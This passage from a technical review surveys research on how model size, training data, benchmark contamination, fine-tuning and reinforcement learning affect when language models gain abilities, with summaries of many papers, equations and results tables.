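They also built an artificial task with a known correct pattern. Each digit of the output depended on three of 16 input digits, and the model had to learn which three. Its total loss fell in steps, one each time it learned the pattern for another output digit. When the researchers added the correct pattern to the model's attention from the start, it learned the task smoothly and almost at once. Longer inputs made the search harder. With 32 digits, models could still learn patterns that used very few or nearly all of the inputs, but they made no progress on some patterns that used a number in between.

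The benefit of extra parameters also depended on where they were added. Adding attention heads kept improving performance on the artificial tasks, while enlarging each head helped little beyond a minimum size. Two models with the same number of parameters could therefore differ in how soon they learn a pattern. It is not yet known whether abilities such as planning a long piece of software depend on attention patterns in the same way.

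### Does an ability appear at a certain loss?

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) propose in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that an ability appears when pre-training loss falls below a certain value, whatever combination of parameters and tokens produces that loss.

"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" compares models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, trained on up to 3 trillion tokens from the same collection of English and Chinese text and tested throughout training on 12 benchmarks. When scores were plotted against loss, the points from all three models fell on the same curves. On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the beginning. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of the school mathematics test GSM8K), all three models scored no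 better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. The paper also tests 28 smaller models trained from scratch on 33 billion to 500 billion tokens, and again models with the same loss had similar scores.

The threshold also held under the Brier score. Brier scores on MMLU started to improve before the loss reached 2.2, but they were still no better than 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of four options the same probability.

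Suppose that the unavoidable loss L₀ is 1.7 and that α and β are both 1/3. To reach a loss of 2.2, the size term and the data term in the equation must add up to 0.5. One model might have a size term of 0.3 and a data term of 0.2. Another, with 3.4 times as many parameters and 3.4 times fewer training tokens, would have a size term of 0.2 and a data term of 0.3. Both would have the same loss and the same training compute, and according to Du and colleagues, they would have the same abilities. A model with a size term above 0.5 could not reach that loss, however much text it was trained on.

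If this is right, it is a mistake to ask whether more parameters or more tokens produced such an ability, because both lower the same loss. A threshold in size appears only because researchers usually hold the number of tokens roughly constant. The argument covers the amount of data, not its content. Du and colleagues used one collection of text and one way of splitting it into tokens, and they warn that losses from different collections are not directly comparable. Other experiments have found that changing the data alters the relationship between loss and ability.

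The evidence for a shared curve is much broader than the evidence for a threshold. The 28 smaller models all stayed close to guessing on the four late-starting benchmarks, so the threshold value of 2.2 is based on three training runs. Du and colleagues found the same curves in Meta's LLaMA models, but on six benchmarks of general knowledge and common sense. The exception was the largest LLaMA model, which early in its training did worse than smaller ones with the same loss. Du and colleagues suspect that smoothing in the published charts caused this.

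Zhao and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with Du and colleagues' finding. Across 80 altered copies of a Qwen model, loss on the training mixture formed a single smooth cluster, while loss on MMLU questions split into separate groups. Models with nearly the same overall loss can therefore differ in whether they have acquired a particular ability. Du and colleagues could not have seen this because they trained only one model per configuration. Both findings would make sense if loss determined a model's chance of acquiring an ability, so that whether a model near the threshold acquired it was a matter of luck.

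*Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning* (2026) provides a counterexample from video models trained to predict the results of a series of actions. After training on the same 1.5 million videos, a model with 1 billion parameters had a lower prediction error than one with 70 million, but it did worse on all three measures of reasoning.

Pachocki applies the loss view to OpenAI's own models. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the company gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. It expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.7. The losses can be compared across models, but the models almost certainly differ in training data and post-training, so the series cannot show that loss alone was responsible for the new abilities. This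 makes it a weaker test than Du and colleagues' experiment.

### Diminishing returns

Reasoning models, which write out a chain of steps before they answer, also improve with size, but less than proportionally. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, tested five models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters on four tasks of adjustable difficulty. When the task was to add up a list of numbers, every model's success rate fell roughly exponentially as the list got longer. The length a model could typically handle rose from about 26 numbers for the smallest model to about 364 for the largest.

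That is 14 times the length for 47 times the parameters. On the fitted curve, doubling the parameters multiplies the length by 1.61, so doubling the length takes about 2.7 times as many parameters. This gradual trend would again look like a jump on a test of fixed difficulty. If the success rate starts at 100% and falls exponentially towards zero as the lists get longer, the smallest model would correctly add about 2% of lists of 100 numbers and the largest about 76%.

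Larger models did not reach correct answers in noticeably fewer tokens. Laber and colleagues suggest this is because an algorithm requires a certain number of steps, or because developers do not reward brevity in training. The result may not be general, since in *When2Think* (2026) the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo-3 was more accurate than the 7-billion-parameter version and used fewer tokens.

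The models Laber and colleagues studied are a less pure test of size than Pythia. DeepSeek made all five by distilling its R1 model into four Qwen models and a larger Llama model. The Qwen and Llama models had different pre-training data and split text into tokens differently, as the researchers acknowledge.

### How far small experiments predict large models

Controlled experiments are affordable mainly with small models. If a developer increases parameters and training tokens in proportion, the compute required rises with the square of the model's size. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculate that a single run with 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million or 65,536 runs with 4 million. The value of small experiments for understanding large models therefore depends on how well their results predict those of larger runs.

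Lourie and colleagues found that scaling laws, the equations that link loss to size and data, hold down to 4 million parameters, provided that researchers tune each model carefully by trying out settings such as the learning rate. Many researchers had concluded that the laws are unreliable below about 100 million parameters. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, no law was visible. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

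Small models need careful tuning because few combinations of settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If researchers put the same modest effort into tuning every model, the small ones will tend to fall further short of their best, and part of the apparent benefit of size will come from easier tuning.

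Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters and successfully predicted the loss of one with 268 million, but the forecasts became unreliable at larger sizes. When they fitted the law to separate samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes, the forecasts agreed closely near the data but diverged widely at large scales, mostly because the unavoidable loss, L₀, is hard to estimate from small models.

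Forecasting a model's abilities is harder than forecasting its loss. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks improved predictably with scale. They avoid this problem by comparing designs on loss alone, since models trained on the same data tend to have the same abilities at the same loss. This method fails when the data change, and they conclude that small experiments are much less useful for choosing data than for choosing a model design.

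How much a model benefits from rereading the same text depends on its size. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026), researchers trained models of eight sizes repeatedly on the same 1 billion tokens. A model with 127 million parameters reached its lowest loss after about 15 passes, and one with 2 billion after fewer than four. Beyond that point, the larger models also got worse faster.

The best number of passes over the training data can change even within a narrow range of model sizes. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), which used text derived from Wikipedia, a model with 35 million parameters had a lower loss after 36 passes than after 24, but 24 passes were clearly better at 80 million parameters.

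## What does the training data change when scale is held fixed?

Two models of the same size, trained on the same number of tokens, can still differ in what they can do because their developers chose different text. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) studied this by changing one part of the training at a time. They found that, for a given loss on general text, the choice of training data affected a model's test results far more than anything else they changed.

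### Loss-to-loss curves

A loss-to-loss curve plots a model's loss on one body of text against its loss on another. Here the horizontal axis is the loss on general text, and the vertical axis is the loss on the correct answers to a set of tests. Each checkpoint gives one point. Both losses fall during training, so the points move down and to the left along a curve, which has roughly this form:

L(test) ≈ K × (L(text) − E(text))ᵞ + E(test)

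E(text) and E(test) are the lowest losses a model trained on that data could reach. The researchers fit the constants K and γ to the points.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues started with Llama, a transformer, trained on a collection of educational web pages called FineWeb-Edu, and plotted its loss on the tests against its loss on general text. They then changed one factor and trained again from scratch. If the new points fall on the old curve, the factor affects only how far along the curve a model gets. If they form a new curve, the factor changes the test loss that goes with a given loss on general text. The full analysis covers more than 6,000 checkpoints, including some from other groups' published models.

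Changing the training text moved the curve a long way. Even removing duplicates from the Pile shifted it slightly. Changing the number of parameters, the length of text the model reads at once or the optimizer settings had almost no effect, and a new tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) usually had little. Replacing Llama with Mamba, a design that does not use attention at all, also made little difference. The table shows losses for models of about 420 million parameters after roughly 8 billion tokens, averaged over five collections of text and five tests:

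| Training text | Llama, general text | Llama, tests | Mamba, general text | Mamba, tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| C4 (cleaned web pages) | 3.58 | 4.78 | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| The Pile (without copyrighted text) | 3.41 | 4.68 | 3.41 | 4.70 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 had the same average loss on general text, but the FineWeb-Edu model's loss on the tests was 0.74 lower. Switching from Llama to Mamba changed the test loss by at most 0.16. Most of the 0.74 difference came from MMLU, where the loss was 2.24 for the FineWeb-Edu model and 5.33 for the C4 model. The C4 model did slightly better on HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of common sense.

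Size still matters because a larger model usually reaches a lower loss, but the training data determine how task performance changes as loss falls. A threshold such as the one Du and colleagues found, at a pre-training loss of about 2.2, can therefore hold for one collection of text but not another.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained only small models themselves, and measured loss rather than accuracy. Mamba's loss on ARC-Challenge, a school science test, fell smoothly although its accuracy never rose above chance. They also mention an earlier experiment in which gradually adding layers during training changed how loss translates into accuracy, so data may not be the only factor that affects this relationship.

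### Four data mixtures at three sizes

In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy in larger models, training models with 500 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on each of four text mixtures. They used about 21 billion training tokens for every model, with the same tokenizer and optimizer settings.

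C4 contains only web text. Marin is mostly filtered web text with a little code and mathematics, and SmolLM3 has more of both, 15% in total. OLMo3 includes 12.6% academic papers. The table gives accuracy on ARC-Easy (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues), averaged over the second half of training:

| Mixture | ARC-Easy, 500M | ARC-Easy, 1B | ARC-Easy, 3B | HellaSwag, 500M | HellaSwag, 1B | HellaSwag, 3B |
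|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 35.9% | 37.6% | 41.4% | 37.7% | 42.2% | 48.0% |
| SmolLM3 | 53.5% | 57.4% | 61.9% | 36.3% | 39.5% | 44.9% |
| OLMo3 | 38.1% | 39.8% | 39.2% | 33.4% | 35.0% | 35.2% |
| Marin | 51.1% | 56.0% | 60.5% | 36.5% | 41.6% | 47.4% |

On ARC-Easy, the smallest model trained on SmolLM3 scored 12 points higher than the largest model trained on C4, even though the C4 model used about six times as much compute. On HellaSwag, the models trained on C4 scored highest at every size.

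The effect of size also depended on the data. Going from 500 million to 3 billion parameters added 9.4 points on ARC-Easy with the Marin mixture but only 1.1 points with OLMo3. Someone who had used only OLMo3 would have concluded that size hardly matters for this test. Chance is unlikely to explain gaps of this size, because Yamaguchi and colleagues trained the largest Marin model three times with different seeds and its ARC-Easy scores ranged only from 60.5% to 61.3%. But the mixtures differ in sources, filtering and proportions, so the grid does not show which difference was responsible.

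The experiment mainly tested a warm-up stage before pre-training, in which the model reads about 1 billion tokens of artificial sequences of interleaved brackets. Because extra training could raise scores whatever the model reads, Yamaguchi and colleagues added a control run with an equally long warm-up on ordinary text from the same mixture. Compared with no warm-up, the control changed the average score on ten tests by −0.2, +0.4 and +0.2 points at the three sizes. The brackets added 0.8, 1.4 and 1.3 points, so most of the benefit came from their content.

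A warm-up on bracket sequences, which contain no facts or words, made models better at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in a text. Yamaguchi and colleagues found this gain in all 12 combinations of mixture and size. They found a consistent gain on a grammar test in only one, although earlier researchers thought bracket sequences taught models something about grammar. To match a closing bracket with its opening one, a model has to look back to a particular earlier position, and this skill seems to carry over to ordinary text. A warm-up on another artificial task, which requires only keeping track of which symbols have already appeared, lowered the 3-billion-parameter models' average score by 7.2 points.

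In a longer run with the Marin mixture, a 3-billion-parameter model with the bracket warm-up scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens, while the same design without the warm-up scored 62.0 after 84 billion. About 1 billion tokens of brackets therefore saved at least 21 billion tokens of ordinary text.

### Training on the test task

Newer models often beat older ones trained with the same amount of compute. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) attributes most of this lead on two well-known tests to "training on the test task", meaning any use of knowledge about the tests during training, rather than to better training methods. Some developers add questions and answers to the pre-training text, or rewrite documents to look like exam questions. Others try several mixtures of data and keep the one that gives the best test scores.

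Training on the test task is different from leakage, in which the test questions end up in the training data and a model can score well by reproducing memorised answers. A model can train on thousands of other multiple-choice questions without seeing any from the test. Researchers agree that leakage is an error, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider training on the test task acceptable, or at least unavoidable. They compare it to athletes training at altitude before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City.

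They tested 56 base models (models that have been through pre-training only) with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They divided the models at November 2023, because around then developers began to describe such practices in their technical reports. They then fitted this equation to the scores on MMLU and on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems:

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − cₑ) + θ × new + ε

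Here r is the score a model would get by guessing and C is pre-training compute. Scores stay at chance until the logarithm of compute reaches cₑ, the point of emergence, and then rise at rate α. The variable "new" is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the others, so θ is the average lead of newer models at equal compute. The last term, ε, is random noise.

In a hypothetical example, guessing scores 25%, scores start to rise above that at 10²² training operations (the point of emergence), and each further tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points. An older model trained with 10²³ operations would score 40%. If newer models score θ = 7 points higher at the same compute, a newer model would score 47%.

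At the same scale, newer models outscored older ones by 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same material and tested them again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The newer models' lead fell to 0.5 points on both tests, too little to distinguish from zero. Older models gained much more from the fine-tuning, presumably because the newer ones had already trained on similar material. Some older models rose from chance to well above it.

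A second experiment supports this explanation. Using only older models, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of each of the larger ones and compared the copies with the originals. The copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, close to the lead that newer models have over older ones. When the researchers then fine-tuned both groups, the lead fell to 0.6 points on each test. To check whether the fine-tuning settings had favoured the older models, they also chose the best learning rate for each newer model, and the newer models' lead on MMLU remained at 0.5 points.

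Differences between model families shrank in the same way. Before fine-tuning, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 did better on both tests than Llama 2 at similar compute, and every Pythia model scored at chance, so a researcher could not have told from Pythia's scores whether making the models larger helped. After fine-tuning, all three families followed nearly the same trend.

Training may still have improved in other ways. Developers had begun to train smaller models on far more tokens than would give the lowest loss for a given amount of compute, because small models are cheaper to run. Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, closely matches Llama 2 70B, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens with similar compute. A comparison at equal compute shows no progress here, even though the newer model has only about a ninth of the parameters. Better data may have helped make up for the smaller size.

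### How the point of emergence moves

The same fine-tuning changes the scale at which an ability appears. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the older models on MMLU at several stages of the fine-tuning and estimated the point of emergence at each stage. They also fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of compute and measured how much of the variation in accuracy the line explained.

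| Training examples so far | Compute at which MMLU scores leave chance | Variation explained by a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 63% |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 80% |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 91% |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 95% |

After 64,000 examples, the ability appeared at about one twenty-third of the original compute. That is roughly the difference between the Pythia models with 6.9 billion and 410 million parameters. As the threshold fell, the sharp bend in the curve became a nearly steady rise.

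As in Du and colleagues' experiment, the bend remains under the Brier score. This is probably because models must answer MMLU questions with a letter. If a model has not learned to connect an answer with its letter, the probabilities it assigns to A, B, C and D contain almost no information about the answer, so no scoring method can recover it.

### Ability or answer format

An obvious objection is that the fine-tuning taught the older models only how to take the test. If so, the equal scores would be weak evidence of what the models can do.

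Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues examined this by changing the question format. ARC Challenge and HellaSwag normally use a cloze format, in which the model never sees a list of options. Researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each written-out answer and count the most probable one as its choice. In this format, newer models led older ones by 0.1 points on ARC and 1.2 on HellaSwag at equal compute. When the same questions had lettered options, the lead grew to 12.0 and 11.4 points. Fine-tuning all the models on the MMLU practice questions then reduced it to 1.4 and 0.9.

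They also did the reverse with MMLU. The newer models led by about 7 points with lettered options, but by less than 1 in the cloze format. So the objection is largely correct for MMLU, but it also applies to the newer models' original lead. These models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but showed no clear advantage in knowledge. Memorised test questions are also an unlikely explanation, since leaked MMLU answers would not help a model with lettered ARC questions.

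Unlike MMLU, GSM8K has no answer options, so the model has to work out a number, usually in several steps. Some of the 19-point lead may reflect familiarity with the style of the problems, but hundreds of thousands of worked solutions can also teach a model how to solve them. A model that learns school mathematics this way has gained an ability from its data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues separated these two effects on MMLU but not on GSM8K.

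The cloze results are compatible with the grid of mixtures, in which the training text changed accuracy on ARC-Easy by up to 23 points. A model's date is only a rough guide to its data, so older and newer models can be equally good on average even if the mixtures within each group differ widely.

### Predicting emergence by fine-tuning

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found the same shift and used it for forecasting. They wanted to predict when a larger model will start to beat chance on a task while every existing model is still guessing. Using OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's first LLaMA models, they fine-tuned checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter version on different amounts of task data. For each amount they estimated the pre-training loss at which scores start to rise. With more data, the rise began in weaker checkpoints,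 and a simple equation described the shift:

E(n) = k × (log n)ᵅ + c

Here n is the number of fine-tuning examples, E is the loss at which the ability appears, and k, α and c are fitted constants. To predict what happens without fine-tuning, the researchers set n to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt. Van Adrichem and colleagues use the same idea in their hinted forecasts, giving a model help and then estimating how it would do without it.

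Snell and colleagues checked the forecasts against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. On all four tests, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true one. For MMLU and GSM8K, they could predict it from checkpoints trained with about a quarter of the compute at which the ability appeared. For the other two tests, they needed about half. OpenAI has predicted scores over a 1,000-fold increase in compute, but for abilities its smaller models already had.

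The two versions of OpenLLaMA differ only in their pre-training text, and they provide one of the clearest examples of data changing the loss at which an ability appears. Snell and colleagues measured both versions' loss on the same held-out sample of C4 to make the comparison fair. The second version began to beat chance on MMLU and on a common-sense test at a higher loss than the first, so its models gained the ability while they were still worse at predicting C4. The forecasting method correctly predicted this order for MMLU from the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, all of which still scored at chance.

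A forecast of how large a model must be to gain an ability applies only to the training data behind that forecast. On APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, Llama 2 solved 0.04% of problems at 7 and 13 billion parameters and 0.16% at 70 billion. Snell and colleagues estimate that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of roughly 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this estimate because Meta did not train a larger Llama 2. Meta reportedly did not choose the training text with programming in mind, so a mixture with more code might well have lowered the figure.

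Snell and colleagues fine-tuned on MMLU's own test questions and evaluated on a separate set from the same source, while Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used questions from other tests. Both teams saw the threshold fall. Neither team explains what changes inside the model, and Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning builds the ability or brings out one that was already there.

### Near-duplicates of test questions

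A training question can match a test question in substance but not in wording, which puts it between a leaked question and general practice. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) calls training on such questions soft contamination. It defines a training example as a semantic duplicate of a test question if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the test question.

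Researchers searched the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish. The search covered all of the post-training data and a 1% sample of the pre-training data, about 260 gigabytes in total. A program found the passages most similar in meaning to each test question, and a separate language model judged whether they were duplicates. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the problems in a test built from the programming contest site Codeforces. The Codeforces figure is a lower bound because the search covered so little of the pre-training data and the judge missed some duplicates.

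Developers usually filter test questions out of training data by looking for matching strings of words. Spiesberger and colleagues tried several published filters on the duplicates they found, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. So the standard checks for leakage do not rule out this kind of overlap.

Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in a test, then tested it on both halves. On MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles in story form, accuracy rose from 66% to about 86–88%. It rose as much on the half the model had never seen, so the model had not simply memorised answers. But its score on a different set of detective puzzles did not change. They call it shallow generalization when a model improves on a whole test but not on related ones.

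The evidence for shallowness is weaker than the evidence for the gain. Olmo 3 scored 28% on the detective puzzles, where guessing gives about 24%, so the test may simply have been too hard to register an improvement. The other tests gave mixed results:

- With reworded duplicates of MBPP, accuracy rose by 8.7 points on the half used for training and 7.2 on the other half. The score on HumanEval, a related programming test, also rose, from 55.3% to 67.0%, which suggests that the model learned something broader.
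- On a set of logic puzzles called ZebraLogic, reworded duplicates barely helped, and one combination of changes lowered accuracy by more than 8 points.

Training on passages that resembled the test questions in topic but did not duplicate them produced no real gain on any of the three.

Spiesberger and colleagues then tested a more realistic rate of duplication. They estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 post-training examples duplicate any given MBPP problem. Applying this rate to 125 MuSR puzzles put 500 duplicates among 10,000 examples. After ten passes through the data, Olmo 3 and two Qwen models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen puzzles than they did after training without duplicates. Part of Olmo 3's difference arose because its accuracy when trained without duplicates fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth pass. The Olmo 3 data contains no natural duplicates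 of MuSR puzzles, so the experiment shows only that duplicates at this rate could affect a score, not that they affected Olmo 3's own.

A score that rises between two models may therefore reflect a growing number of near-duplicates in the training data, even when both developers have removed every copy of the test. Larger training sets probably contain more near-duplicates, which is another way that size can raise scores without any change in the network. Spiesberger and colleagues add that such gains are partly shallow but not an illusion. A model that generalises poorly can still be useful if its training data cover most of the tasks that people bring to it.

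### Distillation and synthetic data

All these comparisons treat data and scale as separate causes, but the two are harder to separate when a model wrote the data. In distillation, the formula C ≈ 6ND covers only the compute used to train the student model, not the compute that went into its stronger teacher.

The mathematics problems that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used come from two public collections, MetaMathQA and Orca-Math, both built largely with OpenAI's GPT models. One pass through their 200 million tokens takes a model with 7 billion parameters about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 0.01% of the compute Meta used to pre-train the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Older models gained 22 points on GSM8K with almost no extra compute of their own, but they also benefited from the far larger training runs behind the GPT models.

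The MuSR result also depended partly on a teacher model. Olmo 3's post-training had not prepared it to write out long reasoning, so Spiesberger and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write a worked solution for each training question. The same fine-tuning produced larger gains with a better teacher. The questions had not changed, so part of the improvement came from the quality of the solutions. This would count as an effect of training data, but the data improved because the teacher model was more capable.

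Synthetic data can improve a model without coming from a teacher model. Yamaguchi and colleagues generated bracket sequences with a short program that follows fixed rules and needed no large training run, and the sequences still improved the models. The benefits of synthetic data therefore can't all be credited to an earlier model's scale. Teacher models also matter because developers often use them to rephrase existing material in bulk, which creates semantic duplicates on a large scale, as Spiesberger and colleagues point out. If the original material resembles a test, the rephrased versions will too, and filters that look for matching words will miss most of them.

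Adding the teacher's compute to the student's would not solve the accounting problem, because one teacher can be used to train thousands of students, and its full compute would be counted again for each one.

To test whether distillation explains a developer's progress, researchers would have to train copies of the same student model on the same questions, using solutions from a strong teacher for one copy, a weak teacher for another and human experts for a third. The gap between the copies trained on the strong teacher's solutions and the experts' solutions would show what the teacher added beyond good examples. Outsiders cannot do this for most commercial models, because they don't know which questions the developer used or where the answers came from. Forecasts based on loss may not help either. Snell and colleagues warn that a distilled model may not have the same abilities as an ordinary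 one with the same pre-training loss.

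## Does later training create abilities or bring out what is already there?

A base model, which has only been pre-trained, can fail a mathematics problem 50 times before solving it. After reinforcement learning, it may solve the same problem on the first attempt. Researchers disagree about whether the model has gained an ability or only become more consistent. If it has only become more consistent, the ability came mostly from the scale and data of pre-training.

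### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

The type of reinforcement learning at the centre of this dispute uses a program to check the model's answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists answer checkers, compilers, unit tests (small programs that test other programs) and proof checkers as examples. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and any other answer gets 0.

In a common method called GRPO, the model writes a group of attempts at each problem, and the training procedure compares them:

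advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the correct attempts more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts fail, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most require new reasoning therefore give no training signal.

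To find out what a model can do with repeated attempts, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The score for a whole test is the average over its problems. Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 at the same time, as in this invented test of two problems:

| | Success rate, problem A | Success rate, problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
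|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

### The case that training only sharpens

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those and on 821 others:

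| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained model solves far more problems than the base model when each gets one attempt per problem, but slightly fewer when each gets 256. After step 150 of training, the share of problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose by another 16 percentage points on the training problems but by only 3 on new ones.

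The trained model also solved almost no problems that the base model could not. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, a Qwen base model solved 23 in repeated attempts and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score, so Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. With enough attempts, the base model also overtook the trained one in programming, where guessing is very unlikely to pass every unit test.

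By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its solutions) beat its base model at every value of k. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can give a model new ways of reasoning, whereas reinforcement learning only makes its existing ones more likely.

More recently, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found the same crossing when it compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with its trained version on 120 AIME problems. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scored 19.8% and the base model 10.3%. With 256 attempts, they scored 61.4% and 61.6%. The researchers then had the base model write the answers and substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' most probable tokens differed. This changed only about 4% of tokens but recovered 90.5% of the single-attempt gain. Forcing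 the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35%. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule, to imitate the trained model's habit of checking its work, cut accuracy from 10% to 4.5%, so the trained model must have learned when to pause.

The mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, more than the trained model did. The trained model's better choices therefore don't have to come with a narrower range.

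Limits on answer length can make a gain look like new knowledge. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 released models with the reasoning models their developers had started from, and divided each gain into three parts: finishing before the token limit, being right more often when finished, and solving problems the starting model could not. A problem counted towards the third part only if the starting model finished all eight attempts and got them all wrong. Yang also subtracted the problems that only the starting model solved.

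At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. Newly solvable problems added at most 2.1 points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and only 3.5% of the successes held up. But the starting models had mostly learned long reasoning by distillation, which may have left less for reinforcement learning to add.

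### The case that training can create

In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues argue that earlier reinforcement learning runs were too short. They report that after much longer training, models find strategies that the base model does not produce "even under extensive sampling". *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* also repeats the pass@k experiments and finds that training can extend what a model is able to solve.

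According to NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, the gains from ProRL's longer training shrank after thousands of steps, and performance sometimes began to fall. The company therefore had the model make more attempts at each problem during training. Yue and colleagues had found a small benefit from raising that number from 8 to 32, although the base model still did better when both models were allowed many attempts per problem at test time (large k). Yang's sample includes a later version, ProRL v2, whose entire gain on physics at its own token limit came from finishing more of its answers.

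The clearest evidence that later training creates abilities comes from an experiment in which the researchers knew everything in the model's training data. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) invented a language of 20 symbols with rules for replacing a short string with a single symbol. They pre-trained a small model on chains of single replacements, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to reduce a long string to one symbol. They rewarded only correctly formatted answers with the right final symbol.

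The model could write at most 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems one replacement at a time. At the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems, with 1,024 attempts at each. The trained model solved some within 16 attempts, even though its training had not included problems that hard. It had learned valid shortcuts that merge several replacements into one. If "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", for example, it could turn "bae" directly into "a". No such shortcut had appeared as a step in pre-training.

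The same researchers found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, which they trained to simplify logic circuits. At four levels where the step-by-step solution was too long, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits within 16 attempts. The starting model rarely solved any within 1,024 attempts. On seven of nine circuits, the trained model also correctly used a type of shortcut it had never needed in training.

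These results conflict with Yang's less than they seem to. Abdulsalam and colleagues made problems hard by limiting the length of the answer, so Yang's method would probably attribute much of the gain to finishing within the limit. With a longer limit, the base model might have succeeded without shortcuts. But the shortcuts are still new procedures that generalised, so the trained model learned more than how to write the same solution in fewer words.

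*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. It argues that reinforcement learning improves small steps the model can already do, which makes complex reasoning possible. Suppose a task has 20 independent steps and the base model gets each right 60% of the time. It will complete the task about once in 27,000 attempts. If training raises the rate to 95% per step, it will succeed 36% of the time. Making existing steps more reliable can therefore give the model, in practice, the ability to do the whole task.

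### What would decide between them

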